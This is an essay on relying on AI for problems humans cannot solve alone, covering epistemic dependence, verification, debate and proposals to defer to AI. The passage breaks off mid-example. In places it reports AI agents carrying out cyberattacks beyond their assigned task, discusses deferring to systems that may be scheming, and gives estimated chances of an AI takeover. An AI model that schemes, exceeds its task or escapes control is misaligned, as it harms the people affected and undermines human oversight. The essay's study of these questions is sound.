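# Relying on AI to solve problems humans cannot solve alone: dependence, verification and human control over what is believed

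## What it means to rely on an answer one cannot check

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief on the word of someone or something else, without having the grounds for it oneself. Patients depend on doctors in this way, and most people who believe that the Earth is billions of years old could not date a rock themselves. AI systems are a new kind of source. They write programs, scientific analyses and, in 2026, mathematical proofs that the people who asked for them could not have produced and often cannot fully check. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from philosophical work on dependence on other people and on computers, which began long before such systems existed.

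### Finding, checking, understanding, acting

Suppose someone needs to split 8,051 into two smaller factors. Finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another until 83 divides it evenly, but checking them takes a single multiplication, 83 × 97. Understanding why the number splits this way takes a further step, such as noticing that 8,051 equals 90² − 7², and therefore (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). A person could also act on the factors, for example by typing them into a program that needs them, without having found, checked or understood them.

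Multiplying two proposed factors of a large number to check them is so much easier than finding them that it hardly matters who supplied them. But there is no short test for whether a ten-year economic forecast is sound or whether a large program is free of hidden flaws, and checking such an answer may take as much skill as producing it.

Different parties can also carry out the four activities. A company could have an AI system find a result, a separate program check it, and a manager act on it, without anyone understanding it. People disagree about whether that would be reasonable, partly because they differ on which of the four a person can safely give up.

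### Dependence among people

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because of its carburettor, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and he asks whether that makes him irrational.

Suppose that A has evidence for a proposition p and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig argues that B then has a good reason to believe p, though an odd one, because B's evidence is about A (that A has carried out the inquiry the question needs) and does not bear on p itself. He gives two grounds for distinguishing B's evidence from evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it. And if each person in a chain believes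 p on the next one's word, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence for p.

B, Hardwig's layman, has not done the inquiry, may lack the talent to do it, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot even follow it. Hardwig still calls B's belief rational. His main reason is that a complex culture contains far more relevant knowledge than one person can hold, so if only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

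Hardwig then draws the stronger conclusion that where expert opinion exists, the rational layman ordinarily should not make up his own mind. Against Kant's advice that people think for themselves, he argues that someone who did so about everything would have cruder and less tested beliefs. The layman may raise objections, but he has to let the experts judge whether the objections are any good. He may check one expert by asking another, but that only lengthens the chain of dependence.

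Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such charges matter more from a layman than from a peer, because a peer can test the expert's argument directly. When the best experts disagree, the layman has to suspend judgement or believe on some admittedly non-rational basis. Hardwig also grants that an expert can have good reasons to believe something false.

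Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors, reporting on charmed particles, very short-lived products of high-energy collisions. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups divided up the analysis, which meant looking through more than two million pictures and measuring 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was reached. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither they nor the experimentalists could have built the apparatus.

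Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between two accounts of who knows what the paper reports. Perhaps a person can know something "vicariously", without the evidence for it or a full understanding of it. Or perhaps only the community knows it, and each physicist is entitled to say "we know" but not "I know". The communal account preserves the old link between knowing and understanding, but denies that the knower is always an individual.

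Computers did some of the sorting in that experiment, but Hardwig mentions them only in passing. Each link in his chains is a person who did some of the work and could be asked about it.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, seven years before that experiment, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, relying partly on a machine. The theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries are to differ in colour. (Each country must be a single connected region, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours.) Francis Guthrie had raised the question in 1852. Appel and Haken later described their work for general readers.

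Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map follows a plan from Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a faulty proof in 1879. The plan is to assume that some map needs five colours, consider the smallest such map, and show that it cannot exist. This requires a list of small arrangements of countries that is "unavoidable", meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. Each arrangement must also be "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest five-colour map, typically because a still smaller map would then need five colours too. If such a list exists, the smallest five-colour map would have to contain an arrangement that cannot occur in it, so no map needs five colours. Kempe's list had four entries, a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. His argument was correct for the first three but failed for a country with five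 neighbours. Appel and Haken replaced his list with one of about 1,500 more complicated arrangements.

To show that a list is unavoidable, Appel and Haken drew a point for each country, joined the points of neighbouring countries, and gave every point with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. The charges on any map add up to 12, so at least one point must have a positive charge. They then moved charge between points by fixed rules and listed every local pattern in which positive charge could remain, so every map must contain at least one of those patterns. They did the final version of this part by hand, working through about 10,000 cases, and estimated that a person could check it in a couple of months.

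Testing whether an arrangement is reducible means going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it, and each extra country in the ring multiplied the computing time by about four. The proof needed rings of up to 14 countries. The project used 1,200 hours on three computers, and the final proof included reducing 1,482 arrangements. No one could redo those computations by hand. The journal's referees checked the charge-moving part from the authors' notes and ran an independent program to check the rest.

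The computer also helped Appel and Haken find their proof. An early program for moving charge began to produce strategies that they called "often much cleverer than those we would have tried". They later dropped the program and went back to working by hand because they wanted to change the rules more freely than it allowed.

### Tymoczko's challenge

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could accept the four-colour theorem only by changing what they meant by a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his reasoning. A traditional proof is convincing, a mathematician can survey it, and someone could in principle write it out in a formal language. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable, but no person could go through all of it in a lifetime. Accepting it therefore requires confidence in the computer, which rests on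 what people have learned from experience about hardware and programs. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment and that the theorem was the first in mathematics to be known *a posteriori*, from experience and not by reasoning alone. On this view, mathematics would lose its claim to a certainty that no natural science can match.

Several philosophers thought Tymoczko's argument went too far. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. People may fairly worry whether an argument nobody can follow is correct, Teller said, but that does not make it a new kind of argument. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that calculation by hand also has an empirical side, so the computer had introduced nothing new in principle. Swart (1980) held that all mathematical truths are *a priori* however people arrive at them,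 though he also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. In 2008, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, but he denied that this makes it doubtful, because a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more confidence than a mathematician's.

Prawitz usefully distinguishes how someone comes to know a thing from how sure they may be of it. A machine can make knowledge less direct while making error less likely. Later work on the four color theorem supports this. According to *four and more colors of mathematics* (2023), mathematicians fully accepted the result after others had streamlined the proof, notably in 1994, using computers for more of the work than Appel and Haken had, and in 2004 Georges Gonthier checked the whole proof with a formal verification system.

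Understanding did not keep pace with the checking. Thomas writes in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that "even today it is not yet fully understood". Secco and Pereira borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between surveying a proof locally, by verifying each step, and surveying it globally, by grasping why steps of that sort are enough to establish the theorem. People can survey the four-colour proof globally, because its plan fits in a paragraph, but not locally. Even someone who has grasped the plan and accepts the computer's report cannot explain why those 1,482 arrangements all reduce, except by saying that each one does.

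The case is also a problem for Hardwig's formula, because he required every chain of testimony to end with a person who holds the evidence, and no person holds the evidence for the reductions. One could reply that the program takes A's place, but then it is unclear what it would mean for a program to have good reasons. One could also reply that people have evidence that the process is reliable, but this leaves open how they got that evidence.

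### Epistemic opacity

In 2009, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know all of that. San Pedro quotes and examines this definition in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

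Study can overcome ordinary opacity, so a student who cannot follow a statistical method in October may follow it in May. Essential opacity remains however much people study. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. San Pedro and Beisbart both treat opacity as a matter of degree. San Pedro adds that scientists can sometimes reduce it by changing how they build and run a model. Beisbart considers a method opaque to the extent that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

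A modern AI system is more opaque, by Beisbart's measure, than the four-colour programs were. Appel, Haken and their student John Koch wrote the reduction procedure and knew why a positive result from it was conclusive; they just didn't have time to carry it out themselves. Engineers who train a neural network can inspect every number in it and still be unable to explain why those numbers produce good answers.

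People can, however, verify an answer without understanding the process that produced it. If an opaque process gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, one multiplication confirms that they are correct. Opacity becomes a serious problem when no independent check of the answer is available, because a person then has little to judge it by except the process and its record.

### Reliance, trust, deference and control

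Reliance means acting or believing on the assumption that a source is right, much as a climber assumes a rope will hold. Trust is reliance on an agent that can take responsibility for what it says. Some philosophers, including Koskinen (2023) in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, deny that AI systems are such agents. A person who defers to a source, rather than just consulting it, lets its judgement replace or outweigh their own, as Hardwig's layman does with his doctor.

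A working definition of epistemic control has three parts: people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, to choose the questions and the standards, and to stop relying on a source. A hospital that uses AI to read scans could keep the first two and lose the third. Its radiologists might re-read a sample of scans and be able to catch mistakes, while its doctors decide which findings are worth treating. But even if its contract allows it to cancel at a month's notice, the hospital might be unable to stop using the system because it no longer employs enough radiologists to read all the scans.

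### Two dangers

The more obvious danger is that people accept a wrong answer. This happened with the four-colour problem long before computers. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's 1879 proof for over a decade (Quanta Magazine, 2023), until Percy Heawood exposed the flaw in 1890. The mistake did no lasting harm, since much of Kempe's reasoning was sound and was used in the eventual proof.

People may also lose the ability to notice errors. Heawood found the gap in Kempe's proof because he could read the argument and had the skill to check it. If people with that skill become rare, such errors will last longer, and the skill can be lost even while every answer is still right. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable AI output gives people less incentive to understand what they believe, and that this would wear down standards of justification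 across whole institutions. The argument is philosophical, not empirical, but it explains why greater accuracy alone would not remove the danger. A more accurate source gives fewer wrong answers, but it may also leave people with less practice at catching the ones that remain.

Three views of when reliance is warranted address these dangers. On the first, people may rely on an answer if it comes with a way to check it that does not depend on the source's word. On the second, people may believe a source of proven reliability, as they believe a good thermometer, even when they cannot check the particular answer. On the third, people must keep understanding and judging for themselves, whatever checks and records they have. The views differ on how much a check can establish and whether a good record on questions people can check carries over to questions they cannot. They also differ on whether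 reliance weakens the judgement it depends on, and whether people who have come to depend on AI systems can limit that dependence and reverse it.

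## The case for depending on AI

People who favour depending on AI answers mostly argue from need. They do not have to claim that today's AI systems deserve much confidence. Their point is that some work matters a great deal, that people cannot finish it in time on their own, and that checking all of an AI system's work could take nearly as long as doing it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some important problems exceed what people can solve in the time available.
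2. AI systems can solve some of those problems.
3. Checking every result in full would give up most of the gain.
4. Refusing the help also has costs.

The conclusion is that people should sometimes act on AI answers that they have not fully checked.

Each of the four premises is true of some problems, but the argument holds only if all four are true of the same problem. AI systems have shown the most ability on problems whose answers people or programs can check, because checking is how people know that the systems succeeded. Checking those answers often takes little time or effort, so people give up little by doing it. Where checking is harder, there is less evidence that AI systems can do the work at all.

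### Who sets the deadline

Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Nobody had chosen how much time they had to save him. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

Other deadlines come from AI development itself. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny discuss how to safely defer to AI systems, which means letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. They mostly have in mind a developer with little time before an outside danger arrives, such as a less careful AI project, a foreign adversary or terrorists with access to AI. They argue that as AI systems become more capable,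 a developer that refuses to defer will first fall behind its competitors and eventually find refusal unworkable.

If the hurry comes from AI development, slowing development would give people some of the time they lack. Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, though he did not propose that companies stop training models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because companies were increasingly using AI systems to build the next ones, and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the company Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and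 then seeking agreement with authoritarian states.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Greenblatt and Stastny largely accept the objection. They write that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated, in his own judgement, a 7% chance of an AI takeover under the plan that assumes the most will to act and a 75% chance where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He still recommended putting most effort into plans that assume fairly little will, because he did not count on getting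 more.

Later events give some support to his caution. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. A slowdown could also be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal.

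Slowing down might also postpone the handover without removing the reason for it. One of Plan A's writers has said that people should probably still hand most of the remaining problems to AI systems at the end of the scenario, and that making the systems philosophically competent enough for this could be very difficult. A slowdown also would not help a patient who needs a cure this year. But ten more years would let people learn much more about the systems before deciding whether to depend on them. A company racing its rivals therefore cannot treat its shortage of time as fixed, at least while it could still help bring about a slowdown.

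### What checking costs

Mathematics offers good evidence that AI systems can solve problems that people have failed to solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture that Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in 1966, about sets of large whole numbers in which no number divides another. The proof avoided a step from analysis to probability that mathematicians in the area had taken since 1935, and it surprised someone who had worked on the problem for many years. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, so they did not need to trust the model to accept this one.

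Suppose instead that an AI system writes a strategy for managing the risks of AI over the next decade. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that if this sort of work would take people several years and consists of messy conceptual reasoning, judging the result would take the relevant experts years too, or at least many months.

Suppose a project would take people ten years and an AI system finishes it in a month. If people then need a year to check the work, the whole job takes 13 months, and the gain in speed falls from 120-fold to about ninefold. If checking takes five years, the gain is only about twofold. Making the AI system faster would hardly help in either case, because checking takes up nearly all of the time.

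This supports the third premise for work of that kind, but the premise is only about checking *in full*. People can check a sample or the steps that matter most, or use other AI systems to help them check. They can also keep doing some of the work themselves. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that if AI systems were ready for everything except strategic choices, people could go on making those choices until later systems were good enough. The effort required for full checking is therefore a reason to check less, but it does not by itself justify checking nothing. The argument from need does not establish how much partial checks and earlier tests reveal about work that nobody can fully check.

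### What refusing costs

Refusing AI help can mean that patients die waiting, or that a more reckless company gets ahead. Greenblatt and Stastny write that a developer might reasonably defer to AI even when this is unlikely to go well, if the next developer would probably do worse. They add that if too little time is left, it could even make sense to defer to systems that are probably scheming, meaning that they secretly pursue their own aims while appearing to cooperate.

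The harm that would come from refusing a source's answer can justify acting on it, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right, so it doesn't justify believing it. Someone slipping off a ledge should grab the only rope in reach, but a longer drop doesn't make the rope more likely to hold. The distinction matters in practice because a developer that follows an AI system's plan only for lack of alternatives should keep looking for alternatives and for ways to test the plan. If the developer comes to believe the plan is right, it has less reason to do either.

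The comparison also depends on who makes it. Greenblatt and Stastny imagine company leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk. Such leaders would think they had much to lose by refusing to rely on AI. Most people who would suffer from a takeover have no stake in which company builds superintelligence first, and could weigh the same odds quite differently.

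### What safe deference would require

Greenblatt and Stastny advise deferring only to AI systems slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. They expect such systems to think no better than top human experts. More capable systems would probably be harder to align with their developers' intended aims and more likely to scheme. They would also do more harm if someone stole or misused them. Greenblatt and Stastny don't think the extra speed from more capable systems would be worth much. Systems at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people, and the slow part would be the months that people need to make deference safe.

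The systems they describe would need skills well beyond programming, including conceptual research, foreseeing safety problems, and making strategic decisions where feedback is poor or never arrives. The systems would not have to be superhuman at everything, as long as their strengths made up for their weaknesses.

On alignment, Greenblatt and Stastny want systems that are *corrigible*, meaning they accept modification and shutdown through an official channel and do nothing to obstruct either. The systems should not seize power for their own ends, and they should follow instructions and a written specification of how to behave, keep people alive, and hold influence and resources that they can later hand back to people. As a baseline, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest the situation should be as acceptable as if a diverse group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers were doing the work.

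Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months, the equivalent of a decade or two of human work. The whole group would have to stay aligned for that long without becoming deluded or forming echo chambers, which would be hard even for a few copies working for an afternoon.

Greenblatt and Stastny do not think the first systems have to be perfect. If those systems are aligned and wise enough, they can make their successors more aligned and wiser, and those can do the same in turn. Systems that start inside what they call the "Basin of Good Deference" tend to improve this way, while systems that start outside it could make things worse with each generation. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they say it is unclear how it works and how easy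 it is to reach.

Greenblatt and Stastny estimate that, given a good start, the AI systems would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, with as little as a month's lead over outside dangers. But most of the difficulty lies in getting that good start. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and they are very unsure how anyone would estimate the overall chance that deference goes well.

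One objection is that human experts on AI safety disagree deeply, so nobody knows what good judgement on these questions looks like. Greenblatt and Stastny reply that the judgement of many thoughtful researchers would be good enough despite their disagreements, because evidence would settle some disputes and the AI systems could pursue several approaches at once. They add that human researchers would face the same difficulty. This is a fair answer to anyone who would leave the work to humans, but it does not show that the risk is low, and Greenblatt and Stastny grant that someone could still find it too high.

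Greenblatt and Stastny also worry that their own plan may require systems that learn from scarce information as efficiently as top experts do. Such systems could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, so they might quickly become much more capable than people. There would then be no safe period when AI is good enough to defer to but not yet far beyond human ability. They guess that deference does not require this kind of learning, but they are not confident.

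### Better reasoning, earlier handoff

If deferring to weaker systems is safer, it helps to make them good enough for the job sooner. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore want developers to improve conceptual reasoning and judgement ahead of general capability. Developers could then defer to a less dangerous system, which would have more time before outside dangers arrived.

They doubt that the market will bring this about. Companies have a strong incentive to improve programming because customers can tell whether code runs, but few customers can tell whether an AI system's judgement on a ten-year question is good. Companies may even have reasons to discourage good judgement. An honest and well-informed system might tell its developer's staff that the company has been reckless, and the company could then train it not to say so.

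Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training AI on tasks that need similar skills but are easy to score, such as forecasting, and paying people to produce data on the harder tasks. Both might help, but nobody can be sure in advance that forecasting skill will carry over to philosophical questions about AI.

Better reasoning could also make a scheming system better at scheming, so the case for improving it depends on what developers do with the improvement. If a company stops training larger models once its systems reason well enough, it can hand over to a smaller and less dangerous model. If it instead keeps training until a fixed date, its final model will be as large as it would have been anyway but better at reasoning, which could increase the danger. If the company never hands over, the time its staff need for checking will limit the benefit.

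### Handing over moral decisions

Greenblatt and Stastny want people to stay in control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI systems should make most of those decisions too. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay is a guest post and does not state Forethought's position.

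Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons for handing decisions over to AI. Developers can build AI systems with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution did not select humans for virtue. AI systems will become far more intelligent than people, and they will be fast enough to keep up with the decisions that rapid technological change requires. The systems should also be willing to revise their values through philosophical reflection, because every past society made grave moral mistakes, ours probably does too, and an AI system that preserved present values would preserve those mistakes.

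Much of the case rests on guesses about how much is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future organised around a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one organised around the right values, and that a future nobody steers by any moral view would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If those ratios were about right, almost any chance of better moral decisions would be worth a great deal. The essay supports the ratios with examples, such as philosophers' disagreement over whether adding people whose lives are barely worth living makes the world better, but gives no way to estimate the ratios.

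Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions to AI systems only after several conditions are met. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, and they should not want to lock in their present values. They should also have done well on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have spent time advising people on important decisions. Their philosophical ability also needs testing, for which the essay proposes surveys of professional philosophers and specially designed benchmarks.

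That last condition is the weakest. Bentham's Bulldog expects a good AI philosopher to hold some moral views that people do not. When such a system reaches a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects, human philosophers have to decide whether it is right or has made a mistake. A good score on familiar questions cannot settle this unless skill on those questions carries over to the disputed one. Bentham's Bulldog proposes asking the system whether there are objective moral truths once people are confident in its ability, but it is unclear whether that confidence would be justified. The essay leaves a fuller answer to later pieces.

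Some people would rather take advice from AI systems and keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison has the same gap. The evidence that Carlsen plays better comes from games, which have clear winners. Nothing comparable ranks moral judgements, so a person's veto of an AI system's moral decision could be a correction or a mistake.

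Bentham's Bulldog also considers the objection that handing power to AI systems would disenfranchise people. One reply is that nearly all future minds may be digital, so keeping power in human hands would exclude far more beings than handing it over. Another is to divide territory, with people keeping the solar system and AI systems deciding what happens elsewhere. The first reply works only if digital minds can have interests that matter morally, which is disputed. The second would protect people's control over their own surroundings, as long as the AI systems kept to the agreement.

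To prevent a company from building an AI system that favours its own interests, the essay suggests that governments act only on plans that the leading AI models from several companies agree on. Agreement would give some protection against one company's bias, but less against mistakes that the models share because developers trained them on similar material. Similarly, Hardwig's layman, who checks one expert by asking another, gains little if both experts got their views from the same source.

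### Whether handoff is inevitable

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in the long run people probably won't make most important decisions, whatever they prefer. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that avoiding deference to AI will become uncompetitive and then infeasible. A company that checks everything will be slower than rivals that don't, and every company knows this.

A prediction like this can help bring about what it predicts. If every company expects its competitors to hand over their work to AI, each has a reason to do so first, even if all would prefer to wait. Amodei (2026) rejects a similar fatalism about AI risk in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that people sometimes pictured building AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster, when the odds depend on what developers and societies choose to do.

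The events of 2026 do not settle whether AI companies can slow down together. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main rivals, support Amodei's proposal, and that OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for a little over two weeks. This is evidence that the race can be slowed, though a short pause by one company is much less than an agreement between governments. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), researchers at the AI Futures Project take a middle position, thinking that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

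Bentham's Bulldog limits the claim by saying that permanent human control is probably infeasible without a very high degree of top-down coordination. This qualification makes the claim a forecast about politics, which political decisions could prove wrong. The claim also leaves open whether handing over control would be good, since a likely outcome can still be worth resisting.

Defenders of deference can reply that preparing for it makes sense even if it is only fairly likely, and that people can prepare for it without wanting it. Greenblatt and Stastny worry more about too little preparation. They expect companies to put off thinking about deference because it sounds frightening, while they go on building more powerful systems. Such a company could come to depend on its AI systems without having decided to or having tested whether they were fit for the work.

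The comparison with floods is imperfect because preparation, unlike building flood defences, could bring the deadline closer. Work that makes AI systems better at difficult, open-ended tasks also makes them more useful to customers, and Greenblatt and Stastny acknowledge that such general improvements would speed up AI progress. Tests of whether AI systems are ready carry less of this risk, though companies could use some of them to improve their products. The tests are also useful to people who want to slow down, because clear evidence that the systems are not ready would be one of the best arguments for waiting.

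## The view that an answer must come with a way to check it

People who check every answer can accept answers from almost any source. One multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051, even if a stranger or a deceptive AI system supplied them. On this view, people can use an AI system's answer without first working out the system's goals or how it works, both of which are open research problems.

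The argument depends on the check being *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, or does so with a probability that the checker can make tiny. It must be sound even when the source is trying to get a wrong answer accepted, because otherwise the source's motives would matter again. A useful check is also *complete*, meaning that a source with the right answer can get it accepted. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a check that rejected every answer would be sound but nobody would learn anything from it.

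Even with a sound check, a source's motives can still matter, because when a question has many right answers, a source with bad aims can pick the one that suits it. For example, a program can sort a company's records correctly and also copy them to someone else. A check covers only the property it tests for, so people still have to work out which properties they care about.

### Finding and checking

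Checking an answer can be vastly easier than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the more familiar example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a filled grid is trivial.

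Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. They count an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where every "yes" has a *certificate*, a reasonably short piece of extra information that lets an algorithm confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. For example, 83 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?"

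Every question in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most complexity theorists believe that NP contains more than P, so that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it. (This could still be true even if a 2026 claim to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long such searches must take, turned out to be right.) Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for ordinary computers either. Even if finding answers turned out to be as easy as checking them, a sound check would still be sound, though people would need less help finding answers.

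### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into such examples. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not very surprising that checking is easier than finding for these problems. His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

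Commenters on the essay objected that the person who asked for the program can reject anything unclear and ask for a program that obviously halts or comes with a proof. One commenter offered a simpler case than Wentworth's. It is easy to multiply two large primes, but hard to tell whether a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. But whoever made the number has the primes and can hand them over, which makes checking easy.

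The halting example shows a drawback of the checking view. Some right answers have no certificate that their source can supply, so a strict checker has to reject them along with the wrong ones. This does not refute the view, which recommends rejecting any answer that lacks a certificate.

Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when an adversary is looking for cases that will fool the checker. He wrote that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. A commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that a meaningful chance of catching cheating is enough for delegating work to AI. Whether it is enough depends on how much harm one undetected failure would do.

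The best reply is that flaws are often easier to confirm than to find. A security hole in a large program can take months to find, but confirming it afterwards is usually quick. Jan Leike makes the same point in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and suggests having one language model point out possible bugs in another's code for a person to confirm. One of Wentworth's critics asked for counterexamples, meaning tricks in a program that stay hard to recognise even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly miss such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. The critic answered that people can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. The critic had also looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking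 code with hidden malicious behaviour and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. These arguments are convincing for software, but a person who claims that a ten-year strategy has a flaw may have no way to demonstrate it before the strategy fails.

Confirming that some flaws are real also does not show that there are no others. Another commenter pointed out that people could keep fixing the problems an AI system reports without ever having grounds to believe it when it reports that none remain. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists a website like Instagram among the things that take years to build but that anyone can check quickly. Visitors can check that the pictures load, but they cannot check that the site is secure against attackers.

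### Questions with no known short certificate

The claim that a strategy is the best one available covers every alternative. Naming a better strategy would refute it, but there is usually no comparably short way to prove it if it is true. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of Go. Someone who sees a move chosen by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than people, cannot judge it without being about as strong as AlphaZero. A move is best only if it holds up against every reply, and a certificate that covered all the replies, and the replies to those, would be astronomically long. Nobody has found a much shorter certificate for questions like this, and most theorists doubt that one exists, though this too is unproved.

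Strategies pose a further difficulty because people have to judge how good their results would be, and no formula captures that judgement. In Go, the rules determine who has won.

### Interactive proof

A checker who can ask questions can sometimes establish more than one who only reads a proof. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend insists that their colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, he has excellent evidence that the colours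 differ, even though he can't see the difference.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that an efficient verifier can check any claim in the class PSPACE in this way. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is which player wins a game of Go under perfect play, with a limit on the number of turns.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such theorems apply only to tasks with an exact mathematical definition. They are false in general for computations that consult a "black box", which gives answers but whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, and most of what people want from AI depends on it at some point.

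### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei add a second prover with the opposite interest. In their game, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

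Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers. Alice says it is 50,007. Bob has added the numbers and knows it is 50,000. The judge has no time to add them.

1. Alice has to state separate totals for the first 512 numbers and the last 512. She gives 24,600 and 25,407, and the judge confirms that these add up to 50,007.
2. Since her overall total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong as well. Bob knows that the second half really comes to 25,400, so he picks that half.
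3. Alice splits the second half into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each. Bob again picks a group whose total is false, and they carry on in this way.
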